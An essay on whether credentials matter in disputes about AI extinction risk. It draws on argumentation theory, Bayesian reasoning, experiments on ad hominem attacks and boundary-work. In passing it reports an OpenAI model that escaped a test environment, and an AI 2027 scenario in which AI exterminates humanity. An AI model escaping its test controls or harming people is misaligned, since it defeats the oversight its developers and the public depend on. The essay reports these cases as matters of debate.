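# "Stay in your lane": objections to credentials in disputes about AI risk

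## The phrase, the disputants and the terms

The credentials objection is the claim that an audience should discount a speaker who lacks a qualification, a post or practical experience in the relevant field. It comes up regularly in disputes over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Within days, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) replied in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that such claims came from people "without the experience, wisdom, or credentials" to make them.

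Bode pointed out that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and Mills (2026) gives the same figure in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon mentions three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. The two figures are compatible, but each on its own gives a rather different impression of Coxon's standing.

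### "Stay in your lane"

The popular short form of the objection is "stay in your lane", a metaphor from driving. American athletes and coaches were using the words by the 1970s. Merriam-Webster's *‘Stay in Your Lane’* cites a football player who said in January 1972 that he had to stay in his lane and not let an opponent fake him out, and its editors trace much of the early figurative use to football. The etymology site Wordorigins, in *stay in your lane* (2026), considers the sporting examples half literal because they refer to a position on the field. It places the first wholly figurative uses in the United States Army. J. D. Pendry, writing in the *NCO Journal* around spring 1995, told sergeants not to waste time worrying about how officers did their jobs.

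By 1998 the army's version was about expertise. Two officers, writing in *Infantry* magazine about preparing troops for Haiti, included rules for talking to reporters. Soldiers were to avoid discussing national policy and operational security and "only talk about your area of expertise", which meant whatever they owned, drove or carried.

The phrase then spread to entertainment, where it could be a complaint as well as advice. The singer Mary J. Blige used it in 2006 to describe how large record companies force musicians to pick a niche and stay in it. It also entered arguments about social justice, where people use it to tell others not to speak for a group they don't belong to. In those arguments, the missing qualification is first-hand experience of being, say, disabled or black, and a doctorate in the subject does not make up for it. The phrase can also be used to confine members of the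 group. Merriam-Webster quotes the musician Summer Luk, who wrote in 2017 that people in the entertainment industry expected a trans musician to release only songs about being trans.

A quarrel about guns made the phrase famous. In autumn 2018 the American College of Physicians, a professional body, published a position paper on reducing deaths and injuries from firearms. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights lobby, responded on Twitter that November: "Someone should tell self-important anti-gun doctors to stay in their lane." It added that the medical community had apparently consulted nobody but itself. Hours later a gunman killed 12 people at a bar in Thousand Oaks, California. MPR News' *After NRA mocks doctors, physicians reply* collects some of the replies doctors posted under the hashtag #ThisIsOurLane. Judy Melinek, a forensic pathologist, asked whether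 the NRA had any idea how many bullets she pulled out of corpses each week. A trauma surgeon in Utah posted a photograph of his scrubs covered in blood.

The doctors did not dispute that people should keep to what they know. They disputed where the lane ran. For the NRA the subject of the paper was gun control, which is politics; for the doctors it was gunshot wounds, which are medicine. Both descriptions fit, and anyone who receives the credentials objection can try the same reply. (The sociologist Thomas Gieryn calls the corresponding rhetoric among scientists, by which they mark off their field from outsiders, boundary-work.)

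The reply has limits. Removing bullets teaches a surgeon a lot about what bullets do, but little about whether a given law would reduce shootings, which is a question of population statistics. The NRA made a better argument on that question in a separate article than in its tweet. It complained that the physicians had relied on weak studies, including one confined to a single rural county in Iowa and another of 106 outpatients at one clinic. Robert Doherty, a co-author of the position paper, answered that the recommendations rested on a comprehensive review of the research and that the paper stated where evidence was limited. Readers can follow that exchange and look up the studies without deciding who is qualified to speak.

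### Who is arguing about AI

The disputed warnings concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who issue them hold what Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". On this view, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. The resulting feedback loop will soon produce machines far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and those machines will transform the world shortly afterwards. People who fear extinction add that nobody may be able to control such machines.

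Self-taught writers were among the first to argue this at length, and the best known of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has no degree. Other writers trained in a different subject. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, helped write "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

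Philosophers, above all Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, worked out many of the arguments that the warnings now rely on.

AI ethicists, who study the moral and social effects of AI, often regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms. Some linguists agree, because the way people describe these systems matters so much. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich on a report about an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment. The report described the software "agents" as if they were staff with projects and workstreams, and Nerlich objected that it never presented the corporations as the responsible investigators.

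Some cognitive scientists, most prominently Gary Marcus and Steven Pinker, doubt that current methods will lead to anything like human intelligence, or that "intelligence" is a single quantity that can keep rising. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls a 2022 debate in which Marcus cited language models that could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander replies that the next model, GPT-4, solved the problem easily.

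Machine-learning researchers, who design, train or study AI systems, are on both sides of the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity once superintelligence exists, according to Fortune (2025). Forlini (2026) reports that Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the same technology. Some researchers who specialise in safety have changed their views over time. Paul Christiano long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe, but after Coxon's resignation he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, 2026).

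### Credentials, expertise and testimony

A credential is a visible sign of competence, such as a degree, a post, a publication record or a system that someone has built. Expertise is the knowledge and skill that make a person's judgments in a field more reliable than most people's. Credentials are evidence of expertise, but a person can have either without the other. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) draws much the same distinction in *Epistemic Trespassing*. Experts in his sense have enough of the evidence relevant to a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it well, which is different from having the credentials and social markers that let someone speak with authority. His experts can still be mistaken. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views turned out to be false.

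A speaker's expertise matters more for testimony, which the audience is asked to accept on the speaker's word, than for an argument, which the audience can check. Coxon offered both. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures sounded calmer in the press than when he heard them talk. Outsiders cannot check this testimony by listening in on those conversations, but his having worked at two of the companies is a good reason to take it seriously. When CNN asked him how extinction might come about, he pointed to the escape of the OpenAI model, which had been in the news. Ball complained that he himself could have made up that story without inside knowledge. Ball is right that Coxon's employment adds little to this argument, but Coxon's short time at Anthropic also does little to weaken it, because the audience can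 assess the argument without relying on his word.

An ad hominem is an argument directed at the speaker instead of at what the speaker says. Its bad reputation is partly deserved, but it is legitimate when the audience has only the speaker's word to go on, which is why courts let lawyers question a witness's honesty and eyesight. Disputes about AI contain many illegitimate ad hominems, or at least many accusations of them. Alexander complained in September 2026 that Pinker had said, or had passed on from others, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Such claims would be irrelevant to whether a machine can be controlled, whoever made them. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) said that the charge puzzled him and that he had never attacked Alexander personally. He stood by his view that most of the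 extinction scenarios are preposterous and asked Alexander to distinguish attacks on ideas from attacks on people.

Gatekeeping means using control over who counts as qualified to keep people or arguments out of a debate without answering them. It takes some power, such as that of a journal editor, a conference committee or a television producer. The NRA had no power to silence the doctors, and its tweet had the opposite effect.

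### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne's term, epistemic trespassing, applies to people with expertise in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack competence. A field, for him, is a set of questions, and it can be much narrower than a university department. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both. His leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace and later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not have the effects he claimed, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

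According to Ballantyne, experts who realise that they are trespassing have a reason to lower their confidence unless they have a defence, such as knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks such defences seldom succeed. Experts can also stop trespassing by learning about the other field. When neuroscientists began to claim that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of their science to judge its bearing on the debate. Ballantyne requires the relevant evidence and skills, and a second degree is only one way to show that a person has them.

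The definition covers only people who are experts in some field. Ballantyne grants in a footnote that people with no special technical expertise can trespass too, but he leaves the question of how to judge them for other work. Alexander the psychiatrist and Pinker the psychologist could both be trespassing when they write about AI, and so could Hinton when he writes about medicine or the economy. The definition excludes a writer with no credentials whose critics consider him an expert in nothing. Critics who call him a trespasser are using the word in the footnote's broader sense, and they cannot simply apply Ballantyne's argument about experts and their defences to him. If the writer has in fact taught himself the subject, he counts on Ballantyne's terms as an expert writing within his own field.

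### What the objection may mean

People who raise the credentials objection may be making any of three claims, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

"You are probably wrong" is a claim about the truth of what the speaker said. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill makes this claim about Hinton in *Fool's Expertise* (The Observation Deck, 2026). Hinton advised in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Cantrill argues that this was bad advice because Hinton had not learned what radiologists do besides reading images. This is a respectable form of the objection because it identifies both the missing knowledge and the mistake that followed. To extend it to Hinton's views on extinction, Cantrill would need some reason to think that people with Hinton's background usually get that sort of question wrong too, and one failed forecast about hospitals is weak evidence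 for that.

"You should not be believed on your word" is a weaker objection, because it leaves open whether the claim is true. After Coxon's warning, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction, and Ball complained that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at the number. Without that explanation, the only support for the figure is Hubinger's standing, and it is fair to ask how much weight that deserves. A speaker can answer this objection, with or without credentials, by showing the reasoning behind the claim.

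"You should not speak" is a demand about conduct, and it is the literal meaning of "stay in your lane." The army's rule for soldiers in Haiti was such an order. The demand needs more support than the other two claims, because a person can be unqualified, and even mistaken, without doing any harm by talking. Ballantyne does say that trespassers mislead bystanders and that real experts lose time refuting them. Yet he thinks it can be proper to investigate questions beyond one's competence, and he asks trespassers to be less confident. They can do that and still talk, for instance by saying what would follow if the specialists in another field turned out to be right.

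Objectors rarely say which of these they mean, and some switch between them within a sentence. Bode called the extinction warning "completely unsubstantiated", which is a complaint about evidence, and then said that the people making it lacked the credentials to do so. Coxon could try to answer the first complaint by producing evidence, but better evidence would not answer the objection that he has no business making the claim.

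## How the argument from missing credentials works, and whether it persuades

Bode's remark about Coxon was only a clause long, and like most versions of the credentials objection it left out most of its premises. Written in full, the argument would run roughly as follows:

- Coxon says that AI could kill everyone.
- Whether AI could kill everyone is a question for a particular field.
- Coxon lacks the degree, post or experience that people in that field normally have.
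- People who lack these things are much less reliable on the field's questions than people who have them.
- Coxon has offered nothing for his claim except his word.
- Therefore, the audience should give his claim little weight.

Bode stated the premise about missing credentials and left readers to supply the others, some of which are hard to supply. People disagree about which field the question belongs to. The premise about reliability is an empirical claim, and it is more plausible in some fields than in others. Medical training greatly improves a person's ability to remove an appendix, but it would take evidence to show that a computer science degree does as much for forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet. Coxon also didn't rely only on his word, since he cited the escape of the OpenAI model.

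Even if every premise were true, the argument would establish only how much weight to give Coxon's word. A critic who wants to show that the warning is false, or that Coxon should keep quiet, needs further premises.

### Walton's questions for experts

The objection attacks a kind of argument known as an appeal to expert opinion. Douglas Walton, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, analysed everyday arguments as instances of recurring patterns, which he called argumentation schemes. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) gives the scheme for this appeal: a source is an expert in a subject that contains some proposition; the source asserts that the proposition is true; therefore it is true. Walton regards this inference as defeasible, meaning that a listener may reasonably accept the conclusion for now but should be ready to give it up when new information comes in.

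He pairs the scheme with six critical questions for the listener to ask:

- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the source an expert in the field that the proposition belongs to?
- What did the source actually assert that implies the proposition?
- Is the source personally reliable?
- Is the proposition consistent with what other experts assert?
- Does the source's assertion rest on evidence?

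If a listener asks one of these questions and gets no adequate answer, the argument lapses. Each good answer makes it stronger.

The credentials objection concerns whether a speaker is credible and has expertise in the relevant field, so it is a legitimate challenge to anyone who asks to be believed because of their expertise. It does not apply when nobody has made such an appeal.

Walton also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutter is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutter is a reason to doubt that the evidence given for the claim supports it. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts this reason, because objects of other colours would look red too, but the object may still be red. Walton's example is Bob, an astronomer who says that Pluto is not a planet. A listener who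 discovers that Bob is untrustworthy loses a reason to believe him but gains no evidence about Pluto. The credentials objection is also an undercutter, though people often use it as if it were a rebutter.

Walton found that some critical questions defeat an argument as soon as a critic asks them, whereas others do so only if the critic backs them with evidence. He and his colleague Thomas Gordon therefore assigned the burden of proof separately for each question. A similar division seems sensible for disputes about AI. A speaker who begins "as an AI researcher, I can tell you" has little reason to object when someone asks about the research. But a critic who says that a speaker knows nothing about AI is also making a claim and owes some support for it.

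The traditional name for the misuse of authority, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, literally means an argument from modesty. Walton describes how an arguer can exploit people's deference by making anyone who questions an expert look presumptuous. "Stay in your lane" can have the same effect, embarrassing a listener into dropping a good question.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi rejects Walton's starting point. He argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak even when their premises are true, and cites evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that the scheme is only a presumption, which stays open to questions, and that Mizrahi wrongly treats it as either a deduction or a statistical generalisation. If Mizrahi is right, however, dismissing people because they lack credentials is also a weak argument, since credentials make little difference to accuracy.

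Lumer makes a different criticism in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*. He grants that the approach stays close to how people argue, but says Walton never developed the schemes systematically enough to lead people to true beliefs, so many of them are fallacious by that standard. This criticism is fair for the credentials objection, because listeners can use Walton's six questions to decide what to ask, but not to decide how far to change their minds when an answer is disappointing.

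### When a personal attack is fair

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, describes the direct personal attack as an argument with a single premise, that the speaker is a person of bad character, and the conclusion that the audience should not accept the speaker's argument. Walton thinks such attacks are often reasonable, as they are against a witness in court. He suggests asking whether the critic has good evidence for the allegation and whether character matters in this kind of discussion. He also asks whether the critic wants the audience to reject the claim outright, whatever other evidence supports it, or only to give the speaker less weight within the total body of evidence.

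These questions work just as well if "has no qualifications" replaces "is a person of bad character". The most useful is the question about the conclusion, which Walton illustrates with a parent who smokes. The parent tells a child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child has a good point if he means that the parent may not be sincere, but he is mistaken if he means that smoking is therefore harmless, because the parent may have excellent medical evidence. In the same way, a reader who learns that a writer on AI has no degree may reasonably stop taking the writer's word, but would be wrong to dismiss the writer's published calculations as well.

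Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, defends personal attacks more broadly. He defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that people commonly make and that commonly deceives them. He examines real attacks and finds that people seldom offer them as a reason for rejecting an argument. One of his cases is a letter to a Canadian newspaper about the actress Brigitte Bardot, who had come to Canada to oppose the seal hunt. The writer listed her convictions for inciting hatred and asked whether she was really a compassionate crusader. Hitchcock considers her standing a proper subject for a reply. According to the press reports, she had offered no arguments, only an appeal, and the press had paid attention to it mainly because she was famous.

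Much of the attention to Coxon presumably came from where he had worked, so it was also fair to ask how long he had worked there. Hitchcock's analysis also allows a charitable reading of Bode, who may not have meant his remark about credentials to support his complaint that the warning was unsubstantiated. In that case Bode committed no fallacy, but the remark gave readers no reason to think the complaint was justified. Hitchcock says something similar about a reviewer who called Allan Bloom's criticism of rock music "inane" and then speculated about Bloom's sexuality. Hitchcock finds the speculation offensive and gratuitous, but not bad reasoning.

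### How far a listener should move

Probability theory supplies the measure of weight that Walton's questions lack. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use it to combine what someone says with how reliable the person is. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A listener starts with odds on the claim and multiplies them by the ratio:

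odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener gives a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. (These figures are invented.) An expert then asserts the claim, and the listener thinks the expert would be three times as likely to assert it if it were true as if it were false. This ratio multiplies the odds, which become 3 to 9, so the probability rises to 25%. If an outsider with a ratio of 4/3 had asserted the claim instead, the odds would have become 4 to 27 and the probability would have risen only to about 13%.

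Now suppose the listener learns that the expert's qualifications are in another subject, and that on this topic he is no more reliable than the outsider. Her estimate should fall from 25% to 13%. If she decides that his word is worthless, the ratio is 1 and she returns to 10%, her estimate before he spoke. Learning that he is unqualified cannot take her any lower. As Hahn and colleagues explain, a report counts against a claim only if the ratio is below 1, as it would be for a liar, who is more likely to assert something when it is false. A ratio of 1/2 would lower her estimate to about 5%, but a missing degree does not usually push the ratio below 1.

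At 13%, the listener still thinks the outsider is probably wrong, which may be why the objection so often sounds like a refutation. But her doubt comes almost entirely from the 10% she started with, so a critic who shares that doubt should defend the starting point rather than bring up the outsider's education.

One related argument does count against a claim. When experts would loudly assert a claim if it were true, but only outsiders assert it, the experts' silence is evidence that it is false. This would be a serious objection to a warning that no machine-learning researcher endorsed. It does not apply to the warning about extinction, which Hinton and others have also made.

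Suppose that the speaker now gives an argument instead of only making a claim, and that true claims always come with sound arguments and false claims with flawed ones. Sound arguments always pass the listener's inspection. If she catches 80% of the flawed ones, the other 20% also pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, and her estimate rises from 10% to about 36%. She does not need to know who the speaker is to make this calculation. A listener who catches only 10% of flawed arguments gets a ratio of 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, and her estimate rises from 10% to only 11%. She learns almost nothing from inspecting the argument and would do better to find out who is speaking.

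Both results are based on the argument alone. Whether the author's standing should add anything depends on whether the author and the listener make the same mistakes. The expert's ratio of 3 would make sense if he endorsed every sound argument and rejected two in three flawed ones. The outsider's ratio of 4/3 would mean that he rejected only one in four flawed ones. If flaws run from crude to subtle, and anyone who can spot a subtle flaw can also spot every cruder one, then a listener who catches 80% of flaws has already caught everything the expert would have, and the expert's endorsement adds nothing. If the mistakes are instead independent, the expert sometimes notices what the listener misses, and the ratios for the argument and the author multiply.

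| What the listener takes into account | She catches 10% of flawed arguments | She catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The argument alone | 11% | 36% |
| The argument and the expert's word, same mistakes | 25% | 36% |
| The argument and the outsider's word, same mistakes | 13% | 36% |
| The argument and the expert's word, independent mistakes | 27% | 63% |
| The argument and the outsider's word, independent mistakes | 14% | 43% |

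The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases, so a competent listener can have some reason to prefer the expert's argument even after inspecting it. But she never has a reason to put the outsider's argument below 36%.

In this example, finding a flaw refutes the claim, but in practice plenty of true claims come with bad arguments. The listener also has to know how good she is at spotting flaws. If she believes she catches 80% of them but really catches 10%, she will arrive at 36% when she should have stayed at 11% or asked an expert.

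### "Argument Screens Off Authority"

Yudkowsky defended putting arguments before credentials in a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He has no degree, so he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Yudkowsky imagines that Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes, each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener called Arthur reasonably gives Barry's statement a 90% chance of being true and Charles's a 10% chance. Then both present equally good, full technical cases with references that check out. Yudkowsky argues that Barry should now have at most a minor advantage. In a second story, David gives a detailed explanation of a claim about physics and Ernie gives an unconvincing one, so Arthur finds David much more credible. David keeps this advantage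 when Arthur learns that the two have roughly the same credentials (both may be physicists, or both clowns). A listener who knows only the speaker's authority can therefore still learn a lot from the argument, but authority adds little once the listener fully knows the argument.

To explain the asymmetry, Yudkowsky uses a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Yudkowsky proposes a similar chain for expert opinion:

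truth → quality of the arguments → what experts believe

Truths tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts respond to those arguments. Anyone who knows how good the arguments are has no further need of the experts' beliefs, or in symbols:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The equation follows from the diagram, so the argument depends on how well the diagram fits real cases. The diagram leaves out any route from the truth to an expert's belief that bypasses the argument on the page, and Yudkowsky admits that such routes exist. Good authorities are more likely to know about counter-evidence that an argument omits, and judging a step may take intuitions that come only from decades of experience. He says he would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he regards this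 advantage as small and easily outweighed, and gives "because algebra trumps authority" as the reason he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

Algebra is a favourable case, because a reader who follows each step knows almost exactly how good the argument is. Arguments about what advanced AI will do contain many steps that nobody can check like this. Readers have only a rough idea of how good these arguments are, like the listener who catches 80% of flaws, so experts' opinions can still give them useful information. Yudkowsky also says that Arthur must be able to understand the technical arguments, since otherwise they are just "impressive noises". The main reply to the essay is that most people fail to understand technical arguments more often than they realise.

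### The reply from helplessness

Scott Alexander made this case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he first posted in 2013 and later republished on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites ancient history, and thought he was obviously right. He then read the rebuttals and found them so persuasive that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. Then the replies to those rebuttals convinced him, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

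Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks, who each had apparently overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he should accept what professors of archaeology believed. He explains that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, the fact that an argument convinces him is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep his prior. In terms of the worked example, he catches 0% of flawed arguments, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his probability stays at 10%.

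Alexander, who now warns about AI himself, observes that even the cleverest people he knows decline to live by some arguments they cannot refute, such as Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. His observation is a good reply to anyone who tells lay readers to ignore credentials and just follow the argument. It can also explain why a sensible person might read "AI 2027", find nothing wrong with it and remain unmoved.

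His reply supports the credentials objection less than it may appear to. It justifies keeping one's prior but, like discounting a speaker, gives no reason to lower it. It also works best when the experts agree. Archaeologists are nearly unanimous about Velikovsky, so Alexander knew whom to believe once he had given up on his own judgment. A reader who defers to Turing Award winners instead of judging the arguments about extinction will find Hinton and LeCun on opposite sides.

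Alexander also limits the advice. He still trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and distrusts it mainly in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He grants that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but adds that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

Yudkowsky and Alexander agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both think that readers should evaluate an argument if they can and look at its source if they can't. They differ over how often readers can, which varies with the reader and the subject. Alexander's experience suggests that readers can test their ability by reading the best cases for and against a view. If they find each case conclusive, their sense of conviction isn't a reliable guide on that subject.

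### What audiences do

Whether the objection persuades people is separate from whether it should. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 American college students a questionnaire with 12 scientific claims that the students were unlikely to have views about, mixed with 12 others. One of the scientific claims, made by a Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma, was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Six of the 12 scientific claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a different kind of attack on the scientist, the research or both. Students rated their attitude to each claim's truth from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and the researchers compared these ratings with the average for the same claim without an attack. They repeated the experiment with 199 adults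 from 39 states. In this table, a negative number means that people moved towards opposing the claim.

| What participants read about the scientist or the research | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
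| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Neither the attack on the scientist's education nor the charge of sloppiness had a detectable effect in either group. The other four attacks had moderate effects that did not differ statistically significantly, so a financial interest damaged a claim about as much as a serious flaw in the research did. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people care less about a scientist's ability than about integrity and good will.

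The experiment does not show that the credentials objection fails, because it tested only a mild form of it. Dr. Martinez had a doctorate, though from a poor university, and a university post, whereas critics of self-taught writers say that those writers have no degree at all. A small effect could also have gone undetected. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the results are compatible with a shift of about 0.2 points among the students and 0.25 among the adults.

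Other research suggests that people do use signs of expertise. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 18 experiments with 14,188 participants, found that credibility cues raised the perceived credibility of information by about 0.31 standard deviations. Cues about the source had a larger effect than signs of other users' approval. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, found in two experiments that people's ratings of claims backed by an expert broadly matched a probability model that included the expert's competence and trustworthiness. Similarly, Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why are we convinced by the ad hominem argument?*, found that people's belief in a conclusion after a personal attack on its source fitted a model in which the attack lowers the source's reliability. On this evidence, audiences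 treat speakers roughly as the worked example recommends, at least in simple cases. Barnes's participants may have learned most of what they wanted to know about Dr. Martinez's competence from a title and a university post.

An attack can also affect what audiences think of the attacker. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, ran an online experiment in which a participant in a scientific debate was either a scientist or a lobbyist and used either neutral or aggressive language, such as calling an opponent's methodological mistakes "really dumb". People trusted the aggressive speaker less and found his information less credible. They trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist but did not find his information less credible, which resembles the distinction between undercutting and rebutting.

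Later work has complicated both findings. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (2020), the same two psychologists tested posts in an online health forum. This time, whether the author was a scientist or a lobbyist made no significant difference to trust or credibility. The psychologists suspect that the single sentence mentioning the author's profession was too easy to miss.

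The finding about aggression is a less reliable guide to persuasion. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (2023) describes four preregistered experiments with American audiences on vaccination and genetically modified food. A neutral rebuttal of misinformation did better than a hostile one in only two of six comparisons, and the average difference was small to trivial. In five of the six, even a hostile rebuttal did better than no reply. These experiments measured attitudes and intentions, while König and Jucks measured what people thought of the speaker and his information, so both results can be right. A rude critic may lose some of the audience's trust and still change its mind if he also rebuts the claim, which "stay in your lane" alone does not do.

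None of these experiments concerned AI. Barnes and colleagues used claims about medicine, energy and climate. In *Attacking science on social media*, Gierth and Bromme (2019) studied comments that attacked researchers' expertise or motives, on the topics of homoeopathy, genetically modified organisms, crime by refugees and childhood vaccination. Several of these topics have a scientific consensus that an attack could weaken. If the pattern in Barnes's results carries over to AI, accusing a company's staff of exaggerating the danger for money should do more damage than pointing out that a writer went to a less prestigious university. A direct test would show people the same warning about AI, attributed to either a professor or a self-taught writer, and tell some of them that the writer has no degree.

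## Which field does AI risk belong to?

Participants in Barnes's experiments did not have to ask what sort of expert could say whether a foot powder reduces the risk of cancer. The answer is much less obvious for AI. A machine-learning researcher may see extinction as a question about how learning systems behave, a philosopher as one about goals and rational agents, and a political scientist as one about whether governments can act together in time. Each description makes a different group look unqualified. A critic who tells someone to stay in their lane has already taken a position on which field the question belongs to, usually without defending it.

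### How scientists draw boundaries

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists take such positions in public. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that sets science apart from everything else, without finding one that withstood scrutiny. Yet funders, journal editors and school curriculum planners routinely separate science from non-science, and Gieryn wanted to know how. He defined boundary-work as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science, for example to its methods or values, in order to construct a social boundary that excludes some other activity.

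Gieryn found that boundary-work serves three purposes. The first is to expand a profession's authority into areas that others hold. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more money and influence for scientists. He described science as useful and empirical when competing with the clergy, because it checked its theories against observable facts. But he also had to compete with engineers and inventors, whose steam engines and telegraphs had led many Britons to think that technical progress did not need scientific research. For that purpose, he described science as theoretical, and as a form of culture that, like Homer's *Iliad*, did not need a practical use.

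Another purpose is to monopolise authority by shutting out rivals. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, anatomists and their allies fought the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from bumps on their skulls. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already shown contempt for it and could not judge it fairly. He compared himself to Galileo and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

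Scientists also use boundary-work to protect their autonomy. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed new controls on research that might help the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from its technological uses when it argued against the controls, but when it argued for funding, it stressed how much basic research contributed to technology.

Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall said nothing false about it, but a true description of a field can still be a self-serving choice among several true ones. Gieryn expected scientists to use the same rhetoric between disciplines, and people who argue about AI have similar choices. Someone who builds language models could call AI risk an engineering problem when an ethicist comments on it, and a matter for society when a journalist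 asks whether development should stop. An AI safety researcher could call the subject technical when applying for computing power, and much broader than machine learning when a machine-learning researcher disagrees.

But self-interest does not make a boundary wrong. The Edinburgh anatomists had professional reasons to exclude Combe, and they were right to reject his claims about skull bumps. Hamilton appealed to anatomists' reputations, but he also tested one of Combe's claims. Combe held that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton measured and found the opposite. Combe replied that the measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Outsiders could learn more from that exchange than from the argument over who was a real scientist.

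### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between two kinds of expertise, rather than only between qualified and unqualified people. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while those with interactional expertise can discuss the work competently but can't do it.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea partly to disputes about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not be intelligent because they have no bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that she could learn a language without taking part in most of the activities it described, but he still thought computers could not be intelligent,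 because nobody could socialise them. He and Evans later proposed the "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that someone who has spent enough time talking with practitioners can, in principle, match them in any test that involves language alone. They call this a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

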